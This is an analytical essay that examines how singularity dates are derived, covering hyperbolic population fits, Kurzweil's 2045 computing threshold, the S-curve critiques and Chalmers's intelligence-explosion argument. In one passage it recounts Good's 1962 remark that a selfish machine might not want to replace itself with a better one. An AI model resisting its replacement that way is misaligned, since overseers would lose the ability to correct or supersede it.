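The economist Michael Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism for the hyperbola. In his model, as Sandberg sets it out, output depends on technology and labour, and income per head never rises above subsistence, so the extra output from better technology feeds more people. Technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, because a larger population has more talented people and new inventions build on old ones. Together, these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, so a = 1, very close to the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting.

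Kremer then found that the percentage growth rate of population had been proportional to the size of the population in the past, as a = 1 requires. This supports the mechanism, but the data are weaker than they look. Johansen and Sornette point out that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. The modelling has already smoothed the figures, so a smooth curve will fit them rather easily.

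In Kremer's model, population grows hyperbolically only if people use extra output to raise more children. When they began to spend it on cars and longer schooling instead, income per head rose and population stopped following technology. Technology might have kept accelerating anyway.

Another model, by Andrey Korotayev, produces the same curve from slightly different assumptions. Technology limits how many people the Earth can support, population grows towards that limit, and the limit rises faster when there are more people to improve the technology. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has defended this kind of model against the objection that population growth slowed in the 1970s. He reads the fall in births as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each, which would make technology matter more and the number of people less. This may be right, but if population no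 longer matters much in the theory, the population curve can no longer test it, and that curve was the evidence that made the model persuasive.

Sandberg describes an extension in which capital, such as machines and buildings, contributes to research alongside researchers. Technology then grows in proportion to capital raised to the power β and existing technology raised to the power θ. If β and θ add up to more than 1, output can become infinite in finite time even if the population stays constant. The essay *1960* by Alexander (2019) applies this idea to history. On this account, slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity in the 1960s because fewer new people meant fewer new researchers. Artificial intelligence might revive it by letting people convert money directly into researchers.

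This argument can be correct without the date being near. It restores a positive a, but how large a is depends on how far money really can buy research, and the old population curve can't tell us that. (William Nordhaus has devised economic tests for whether such a change has started.)

### A second date, around 2052

Forty years after von Foerster, Johansen and Sornette applied his method to United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output over the same period, and stock-market indices, the longest of which was the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They concluded that all the series were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

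A simple fit wouldn't settle the date because many different curves fitted almost equally well. So they first set the date by hand and checked how close the data came to a straight line on a suitable graph. For population, they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the later acceleration. A later date fitted recent centuries better and early ones worse. When they estimated the date by computer instead, the result was 2078.

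In that fit, a is about 0.5, against von Foerster's 1.01, and the blow-up comes half a century later. *End of the world in 2026?*, a tutorial on the Lithuanian science site mokslasplius.lt, likewise finds that a doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well if one also changes the exponent. The data show fairly clearly that growth sped up over two thousand years, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular blow-up date.

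To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette gave the curve waves that become more frequent as the date approaches. They had found similar waves before stock-market crashes and in materials about to break. The best fit for population now gave 2056, and the second best 2079. They then repeated the analysis on eight versions of the data, dropping or adding points at either end. Seven gave similar results, from which they took the figure of 2052. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a different result, and they left it out of the range.

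Fitting the Dow Jones gave 2053. This agreement is less remarkable than they thought, because the wavy curve for population has seven adjustable numbers and few data points, and they kept only five fits to the Dow, rejecting most because the values were implausible. Their ten-year margin measures how much the date changes when data points are removed. It doesn't cover the possibility that the equation is wrong, and their own simpler equation gave a date well outside the margin.

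The simple curve was also already failing. It implies that the population was growing by about 2.4% a year in 1998, but by Johansen and Sornette's own figures, it had taken 12 years to go from five billion to six, which works out at 1.5% a year. Their curve for the Dow reached 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024. That was good for a stock-market forecast, but being a few years late counts against a curve that predicts ever-faster growth.

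### If infinity is impossible

The obvious objection to all these curves is that a finite planet can't hold infinitely many people and nobody can produce an infinite amount of goods, so each model must fail before the date when its curve reaches infinity. Some economists therefore rule such models out from the start. Sandberg cites a paper whose definition of a "plausible" history of knowledge excludes infinite knowledge in finite time, which leaves only a = 0.

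That goes too far because, as Sandberg replies, a model needn't hold for all time to be accurate now. Engineers use Newton's theory of gravity even though it also contains singularities. Rejecting growth models that become physically impossible in the far future would also rule out exponential growth. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential curve eventually overtakes.

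The objection does undermine the predicted date, though, because the model may fail long before then. Suppose, for illustration, that human populations can't keep growing by more than 4% a year, because people can bear and raise only so many children. Von Foerster's formula exceeds 4% from 2002 onwards, so it would have broken down about 25 years early even if nobody had ever wanted a smaller family. The physicist Sergei Kapitza reached a similar result when he built finite human reproduction into the equation. His revised curve no longer reached infinity, and its growth switched from speeding up to slowing down in about 2000.

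Johansen and Sornette reply that singularities are "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that don't occur in reality but foreshadow a change of regime. Physicists treat the point where a substance changes phase in much the same way. In some equations, the quantity stays finite on the date and only its growth rate becomes infinite. In any real system, friction and finite size smooth out the singularity. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster. In theory it would wobble infinitely many times before coming to rest, but in practice air resistance and contact with the table stop it abruptly.

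On this reading, the slowdown after 1970 does not contradict the prediction. It came about 80 years before the predicted date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so they suggest that humanity has already entered the transition. They expect the transition to be irreversible and think that no further invention could postpone it, because inventions drive the acceleration.

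## Kurzweil's 2045: a threshold on an exponential curve

Ray Kurzweil gets his date of 2045 from exponential growth. An exponential curve doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, so he had to choose a threshold on it and calculate when technology would reach that level.

### A definition without a year

*The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life changes irreversibly. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), a magazine article, restates the definition with a few words changed, and neither version gives a year.

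Kurzweil plainly believed the Singularity was close, and he calls it "impending" in the same chapter. But he treated what it is and when it will come as separate questions. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) first explained that the Singularity comes when unenhanced humans can no longer follow technical progress. He gave the year 2045 only in answer to the next question, "When will that occur?" If nearness were part of the meaning, the title of his book, *The Singularity Is Near*, would be redundant.

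Kurzweil's definition, too, would still apply in full if the period it describes came in the 2500s.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such a period because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use the products of each stage of technology to build the next stage, so each stage takes less time. In 2005 he thought that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of technical approach, was doubling every decade. By his reckoning, the whole twentieth century had achieved about 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and the twenty-first would achieve about 20,000. (A strict doubling every decade gives nearer 15,000.)

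He thought information technology was improving faster still, with its power doubling about every year. He also claimed that the growth rate itself rises, because as computers become more cost-effective, companies invest more in improving them.

In Kurzweil's account, computing has grown exponentially through five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limits, engineers moved on to the next, so the growth does not depend on any single technology. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth.

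### From the retina to a billion humanities

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil first estimated the computing power of the human brain. Hans Moravec had estimated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes 10^9 instructions a second for 0.02 grams of neurons. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so Moravec estimated roughly 10^14 for the whole brain. Research on hearing gave a similar figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second to be conservative. For all of humanity, taken as ten billion people, that comes to 10^26.

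Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and that the world would by then be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that price, one year's new hardware would perform about 10^26 calculations per second, matching all human brains combined.

Kurzweil did not call this the Singularity, because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. But he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. The hardware built in a single year would then be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005, so he chose 2045.

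In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument, AI Impacts questioned why Kurzweil set the threshold at a billion. The research group could not see why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive enough, but thought the number might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something dramatic should have happened. It also noticed that Kurzweil compares one year's production of machines with all existing brains, when he needs the total stock of machines. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

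Less obviously, Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace of change but calculates its date from the quantity of computing power. Even if computing power doubled only once a century, it would eventually reach a billion times that of all humanity, without anyone alive at the time experiencing rapid change.

Kurzweil's threshold also comes well after machines overtake people. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a human in a text conversation. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he adds that such a machine would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. If all of Kurzweil's forecasts are right, the singularity would come in about 2029 by Vinge's definition, 16 years earlier than by Kurzweil's.

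### Moving the threshold, changing the rate

Any date of this kind comes from one formula:

date = start + ln(threshold / present level) / growth rate

For yearly doubling, the growth rate is ln 2, or about 0.693. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers in 2005 performed more than 10^9 calculations per second. If $1,000 bought exactly 10^9 in 2005 and has to buy 10^26, the date is

2005 + ln(10^17) / 0.693 = 2005 + 56 = 2061

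The table repeats this for other thresholds and growth rates, with spending fixed at a trillion dollars a year.

| A year's new hardware, compared with all human brains | Doubling every year | Every 16 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2040 | 2058 |
| A thousand times | 2041 | 2053 | 2078 |
| A million times | 2051 | 2067 | 2098 |
| A billion times | 2061 | 2080 | 2117 |
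| A trillion times | 2071 | 2093 | 2137 |

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so with yearly doubling, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the date by only ten years. For the same reason, Kurzweil wasn't worried about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He wrote that the Singularity would come about eight years later if his estimate was a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it was a billion times too low.

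The growth rate matters much more. Halving it doubles the whole wait, from 56 years to 113.

The billionfold row does not contain 2045. To go from 10^9 in 2005 to that threshold in 2045, computing power per dollar has to double every eight and a half months on average. Kurzweil's second level of growth, the rise in the growth rate itself, has to make up the difference. For example, if the rate rose by about 1.6% a year, the doubling time would shrink from 12 months in 2005 to about six in 2045, when computing power per dollar would reach the threshold.

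### What changed by 2024

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still put the Singularity at around 2045 and expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. He now wrote that computing power per dollar doubles about every 16 months. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. If the amount had doubled every year until 2023, it would have grown about 260,000 times.

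His figures support a milder version of the second level. He wrote that a dollar bought 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Dividing out the growth since 2005 gives an average doubling time of about 20 months before that year, compared with 16 months after it. Growth sped up, but it would have had to be about twice as fast to stay on course for 2045. With the 2005 book's threshold and a doubling every 16 months, the date is about 2080. This date is rough because the prices in the two books may not be for the same kinds of machine. If $1,000 bought ten times as much in 2005 as the table assumes, the date would be four or five years earlier.

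Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He pointed to AI's new abilities, including beating people at Go and passing bar exams. He added that the consensus forecast for human-level AI on the website Metaculus, which had hovered between the 2040s and 2050s, had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and at times to as early as 2026. This is good evidence for his 2029 forecast, or at least that it was less wild than critics thought, but it has much less bearing on when hardware will exceed human brains by a factor of a billion.

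The size of Kurzweil's threshold has changed. In his 2005 book he wrote of a billion times all human intelligence, and elsewhere of expanding human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. By 2024 the figure was "many millions-fold". These phrases don't all measure the same thing, so he may not have meant to lower the threshold. But at a doubling every 16 months, the difference between trillions and millions is about 27 years of growth, and he has kept the date at 2045.

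In an interview published by the NZ Herald about his 2024 book, Kurzweil pointed to a graph of the computing power that a dollar had bought over 85 years and said the rising line showed why the Singularity was only 20 years away. Such a line can show how fast computing prices have fallen, but it can't be used to date the Singularity until someone chooses the level of computing power that counts as reaching it.

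### Looking for the knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. The physicist Theodore Modis objected that nobody can define the knee of an exponential curve rigorously. Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, pointed out that any part of such a curve looks like any other part.

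The apparent knee in an exponential curve depends on where the chart ends. If a chart shows something that doubles every year from 2005 to 2015, half of the final height comes from the last year, so the curve seems to shoot up just before 2015. Extending the chart to 2025 makes the vertical axis cover a range about a thousand times as large. The stretch before 2015 then looks flat, and the curve seems to shoot up just before 2025 instead.

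Where Kurzweil sees the knee of the exponential curve depends on when he is writing. In 2005 he wrote that the trends were just reaching it. In 2024 he wrote that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve".

### Why the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a broader version of this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog, The Technium. His main target was a chart that Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten. The gaps range from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to 14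 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall roughly on a straight line.

Kelly argued that a line like this leads to the day someone draws it. If each wait is, say, half of the time left before the present, the waits shrink to nothing at the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years short of the present, and the blogger Kevin Drum had extended it and found that it put the singularity at "now". According to Kelly, the singularity has always been near and always will be, since Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that it was due that year.

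He is right that the chart gives no support to 2045. If the waits were shrinking towards 2045, the line would have to bend at its recent end. A milestone of 1985 is 20 years from 2005 but 60 years from 2045, so the wait after it would be about three times as long as a straight line implies. (A straight line on these axes isn't exponential growth anyway. It is hyperbolic, with a blow-up date on the day of drawing.)

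Kelly's Franklin example overstates the case, though. If the waits between events had been shrinking towards 2005, an accurate chart from 1800 would have bent in the same way, and Franklin could have worked out that two centuries remained. His line would have been straight only if he had picked more and more events as he approached his own time. He quite likely would have, since recent events are more prominent in memory, and the same bias probably explains why Kurzweil's line is so straight.

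Kurzweil defends the chart by arguing that his own choice of events doesn't matter. He combined 15 lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend. But the people who compiled them lived at roughly the same time, so they would all have tended to give the last few centuries too much space.

Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly's essay in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon from outside is difficult but not impossible. This rebuts the idea that he was predicting infinite growth, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the singularity is always near, because difficulty in seeing ahead is what makes the horizon move.

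Kurzweil's own book has a better answer, a parable about a lake. Lily pads cover less than 1% of the lake and double every few days, so the owner thinks it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. The pads' growth has no knee, and a chart of it would have looked just as steep on any earlier day, but the fish still die at a particular time. Similarly, the curve reaches a fixed threshold on a fixed date, no matter when someone draws the chart. Kelly's argument works against a singularity defined only by steepness, but not against one defined by reaching a certain level.

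The owner could have measured the lake, but nobody knows how much machine intelligence it would take to transform human life irreversibly. Kurzweil's billion is a guess at that amount.

### When the curve is an S

The lily pads also have to stop spreading once no open water is left. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argued that all real exponential growth is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises faster and faster, then levels off at a ceiling. Modis had earlier listed 28 milestones that Kurzweil used as evidence for his trend, so the two reached opposite conclusions from some of the same data.

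If L is the ceiling, g the initial growth rate and m the year of the midpoint, then

x = L / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far a pure exponential overshoots | Growth still to come | Time from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 doubling times before |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold | 2.7 doubling times before |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold | none |
| 90% | 900% | 1.1-fold | 3.2 doubling times after |

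Modis thinks the word "knee" can mean something on an S-curve. He places it no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, where the curve begins to fall visibly behind the exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concluded that only about one more factor of ten remains after Kurzweil's knee, but Kurzweil's calculation needs 17 from 2005 onwards.

If Kurzweil was right that the knee came in about 2005, this limit has failed for computing. The 11,200-fold gain since then is four factors of ten, and the doubling time has shortened, whereas on an S-curve it would lengthen. Modis's case is stronger for the economy. He argued that US output no longer grows exponentially, although Kurzweil had written in 2005 that productivity was reaching the steep part of its curve. Kurzweil's definition is about human life, not chips, so slow economic growth is a fair point against him.

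Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth meets limits, as it did for rabbits in Australia, but argues that the limits for computing are extremely distant. By his estimate, physics allows a one-kilogram computer to perform at least 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat. That is 10^16 times the computing power his forecast needs $1,000 to buy in 2045. He also argues that when one kind of hardware levels off, another starts its own S-curve, so overall growth stays exponential.

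Modis answers that there are slow periods between one S-curve and the next. If so, they would delay a singularity but not rule it out. An S-curve keeps technology from reaching Kurzweil's threshold only if the curve levels off below it. The limits of physics don't determine where the curve levels off, because engineers may run out of affordable ideas long before they reach those limits.

Some writers instead define the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-curve, the midpoint where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. On this definition, change is fastest at the singularity, and life becomes calmer afterwards. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis fitted an S-curve to his milestones and put the peak rate of change at around 1990.

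The table shows why nobody could have predicted such a date with confidence. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve and the exponential differ by only 1%, which is less than the error in most historical data, so curves with very different ceilings, and therefore midpoints, fit equally well. At the midpoint, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its original value, and the slowdown is visible in good data. But a pause between two S-curves would look the same, so observers have to wait until growth has kept slowing for some time and no new curve has begun.

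Relying on milestones makes the wait even longer, because an invention's importance may not be clear for decades. If Modis is right about 1990, the gaps between milestones should have been growing since then, but later historians have yet to decide which events from that period count as milestones.

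## The intelligence explosion: an order of events without a calendar

The argument for an intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds design still smarter ones, starts from a hypothetical machine and is about what would follow if somebody built one. Von Foerster and Kurzweil, by contrast, based their dates on curves.

### Good's argument and Good's dates

The classic version comes from I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then argued in four steps:

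1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any human.
2. It could therefore design even better machines.
3. This would set off an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. People would never need to make another invention, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first step follows from the definition. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the reasoning behind the second in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one smarter than any that humans could design, so if humans designed the first machine, it can design one smarter than itself.

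The third step is the weakest. Each new machine has to be smarter, be correspondingly better at designing machines, and use that ability. Good had already noticed part of this problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

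None of the four steps contains a date. Good gave his forecast in a separate sentence, reproduced on the quotation website organism.earth, where he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the "early construction" of one, but that is a claim about what people need, and the argument doesn't use it.

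In the 1962 essay he had guessed 1978. He imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good dates the first draft of the later paper to April 1963, so he gave the 1978 guess and the wider range within a year or so of each other. The abstract of Good (1970) puts the machine's arrival "within a few decades".

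The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's forecast was wrong. His argument is only about what would happen if such a machine existed. To refute it, somebody would have to build the machine and find that it couldn't start the chain of improvements. The failed forecast is still slight evidence against the argument, because if minds are harder to build than Good thought, they may also be harder to improve.

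Good and Alan Turing both described how fast machine intelligence would advance once it had started. According to a note to the 1962 essay, Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed before. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a similar point from Turing in 1951. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long" to overtake us.

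### Chalmers adds the time phrases

Chalmers restated the argument with explicit time limits. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Step | Claim | Time phrase | What the phrase means |
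|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | AI will exist | "before long" | within centuries |
| Premise 2 | If AI exists, AI+ will follow | "soon after" | within decades |
| Premise 3 | If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow | "soon after" | within decades |
| Conclusion | AI++ will exist | "before too long" | within centuries, with perhaps an extra century or so |

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step. He writes that "we might stipulate that 'before long' means 'within centuries'", and adds that the precise values don't matter much. He chose centuries to make the claim conservative while keeping the event close enough to be interesting. In his own, narrower forecast, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by 2040).

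"Within centuries" sets only a latest date, so superintelligence next year would satisfy it. Prinz (2013), a commentator on the paper, nevertheless took the time frame to mean that AI++ won't come in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Every line of the argument also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers chose this definition because counting anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater would reduce the argument to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something stops it.

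He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should manage it much faster. For the second premise, he argues that most methods of building AI can be extended. Programmers can improve a program, and engineers can run a learning process for longer. Brain emulation is an exception, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a smarter one, but emulated brains could help find a method that can be extended.

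The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, he says he was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on it.

The generous time limit helped Chalmers answer other critics. When Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that human-level AI is far off, Chalmers replied that this might rule out its arrival within years or even decades but did little to weaken a claim about centuries. When another commentator suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate, Chalmers gave "seat-of-the-pants estimates" that allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for any remaining structure,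 and a third for the body and its surroundings. Because his argument allows for three centuries of delay, it doesn't need its first event to be near.

### What the argument loses without them

Without "before long", the argument would still be valid but would lose most of its practical interest, because its conclusion might not come true for 100,000 years.

Without the words "soon after", Chalmers's argument would not predict an explosion. He proves the third premise by induction: if each machine in a series can create a significantly smarter one, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. He notes that this proof sets no time limit. To get one, he adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than ours, so that later steps take less time than the step from humans to AI+.

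Robin Hanson's commentary on the paper showed that its conclusion is a weak claim if speed doesn't matter. He argued that ordinary growth will produce superintelligence anyway. Civilisation is already far more capable than it was 100,000 years ago, and IQ scores in rich countries have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". At three points a decade, IQ would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++.

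Hanson had also argued in his commentary that growth may speed up. The human population doubled roughly every 100,000 years among foragers and every thousand years among farmers, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would bring doublings every few months. Chalmers wrote that Hanson gave no argument for such a speed-up. This is a little unfair, since Hanson pointed to the two past jumps, but they are weak evidence for a third.

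The definition allows an intelligence explosion to start in the distant future, but a later start gives slower routes more time to reach superintelligence first. Chalmers measures AI++ against present-day humans. If the Flynn effect somehow continued for 5,000 years, it would add 1,500 IQ points, so people might slowly reach superintelligence before any machine set off an explosion.

### Arrival as a sum

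Chalmers stipulates that "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s. This is a version of a general formula:

arrival = trigger date + transition length

The usual definitions restrict only how long the transition takes. In the abstract of a 2010 lecture, Chalmers defined the singularity as the "rapid transition" from AI+ to superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write that human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to far more capable systems, and Thorstad uses the word "quickly". In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen gives the trigger date as "let's say within 100 years", which suggests that readers could substitute another number.

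People combine start dates and speeds in very different ways. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting a transition that starts sometime in the next few centuries and takes roughly a decade. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports an expert consensus that thinking machines are several decades away or more, yet finds it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks.

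The starting point of the transition is partly a matter of choice. If AI arrives in 2100, AI+ in 2120 and AI++ in 2140, the transition takes 40 years counted from AI and 20 counted from AI+, but superintelligence arrives in 2140 either way. Chalmers adds that the loop could in principle start below the human level, if a less intelligent system could improve itself.

### Would five hundred years still count?

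The length of the transition is the number of machine generations multiplied by the average time each one takes. Chalmers suggests, as an example, that superintelligence might require 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that level takes 49 generations. The transition would then last about four years at one month per generation, or 490 years at ten years per generation.

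Generations might also get shorter. Chalmers quotes an argument from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles for every two years of work the designers experience. Once the designers are machines, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Those four years would start whenever machines matched humans. Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, and later marked the essay as obsolete.

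The gains might shrink too. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

A loop that took 500 years would still have Good's mechanism. But a hundredfold gain in intelligence spread evenly over 500 years is about 0.9% a year, while an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. The comparison is rough, because no scale gives "100 times as intelligent" a clear meaning. Still, growth that slow would probably not be far faster than anything before it, as Good's test requires. The loop would also exceed Chalmers's limit of decades for each step, though he didn't insist on exact values.

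In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson argues that "soon" is informative only in comparison with some other timescale. A cancer that kills "soon" matters because it kills before researchers find a cure, or before a parent has raised the children. He applies this to conflict between people and their more capable successors. If the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, neighbouring generations might still have roughly comparable power and could settle their differences much as our ancestors did. They couldn't do so if a single machine in a basement became more powerful than everyone else over a weekend.

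Over five centuries, machines would become about 26% more intelligent with each 25-year human generation, on the same crude scale. People could probably adapt to that, so it would be odd to call it an explosion, though it would still fit Sandberg's looser meaning of self-improving technology. This is true whether the five centuries start in 2030 or 3030.

### What makes the transition take months or decades

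The most detailed recent work on the transition comes from the research organisation Forethought. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques behind AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories.

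They expect AI to automate these in that order, because software work is entirely virtual while building factories requires advanced robots. There are three kinds of explosion, depending on how many of the loops are needed for rapid progress.

| Type of explosion | Loops needed | Longest delay per cycle | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
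| Software | Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make a new stock of chips | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build new chip factories | about 90% | 10^23 |

The last column measures "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate, but it would start slowly because it has the longest delays.

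Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. Let r be the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The pace of progress depends heavily on r. Suppose AI does all the research, its research effort grows in step with the quality of its software, and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. A thousandfold improvement takes about three years with r = 1.2, about 15 months with r = 3.6, and about 9,000 years with r = 0.4.

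The published estimates therefore range from almost nothing to an intelligence explosion. At the upper end, each doubling would soon take less time than training a new model does now, so training would slow progress unless each new model brought several doublings at once.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues think a transition of minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, and they expect it to last months even with aggressive assumptions. They add that the latest language models of early 2025 were arguably already human-level by the standards of earlier discussions, yet superintelligence had not followed. If so, Chalmers's first step came much earlier than he expected, and the second was slower than the most dramatic stories suggested. But this depends on a loose meaning of "human-level", since those models couldn't yet replace AI researchers.

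In their gradual scenario, software and better chip designs aren't enough, so AI has to expand a whole industry. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In a second, "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then slows until chips catch up. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. They set no minimum speed for an explosion because they consider any threshold fairly arbitrary.

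### When lateness and speed are linked

Almost all of this evidence is about how long the transition would take. We can't work out when AI will be able to do all the work of AI researchers from the time it takes to train a model or build a chip factory. Someone who learns that r is 3 instead of 1 should expect a much shorter transition, but has learned little about whether it starts in 2030 or 2230. To estimate when it starts, we would need evidence about what AI still can't do and how quickly people are overcoming those limits.

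The two terms aren't always independent, though. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle to AI, because nobody had found the right algorithms. If chips keep accumulating during the search, an algorithm found later can run on far more hardware from the first day, which could mean more copies of an AI researcher, or faster ones. Davidson and colleagues similarly expect whoever has the most chips to go through a software explosion faster.

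To see the size of the effect, suppose that the stock of chips doubles every year and that research speeds up with the square root of the number of chips. Suppose also that the work left after the discovery would take 20 years on the chips of 2030. If the discovery comes d years after 2030, the transition takes

2 × log₂(1 + 6.93 / 2^(d/2)) years

| Trigger date (start of year) | Transition length | Arrival |
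|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6 years | 2036 |
| 2040 | 7 months | mid-2040 |
| 2050 | 1 week | January 2050 |

The numbers are invented, and the time needed for training would probably rule out the last row. But they show that, in this case, evidence that the transition will be very fast can also be evidence that it will come late. A later discovery shortens the warning but never makes superintelligence arrive sooner, because anyone who made the discovery in 2030 would still have the chips of 2040 when that year came.

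The effect disappears if hardware is the obstacle. If researchers already know the algorithm and are waiting for enough chips to run it, the first machine appears when somebody can barely afford it. There are then few copies, and further progress may have to wait for new factories.

If AI research is easier than people think, human researchers will reach the trigger sooner and machines will improve faster afterwards. Heavy investment could have both effects too. A high value of r is therefore strong evidence for a fast transition and weak evidence for an early start. The strength of the evidence for an early start depends on how much of the remaining work resembles the work used to estimate r.

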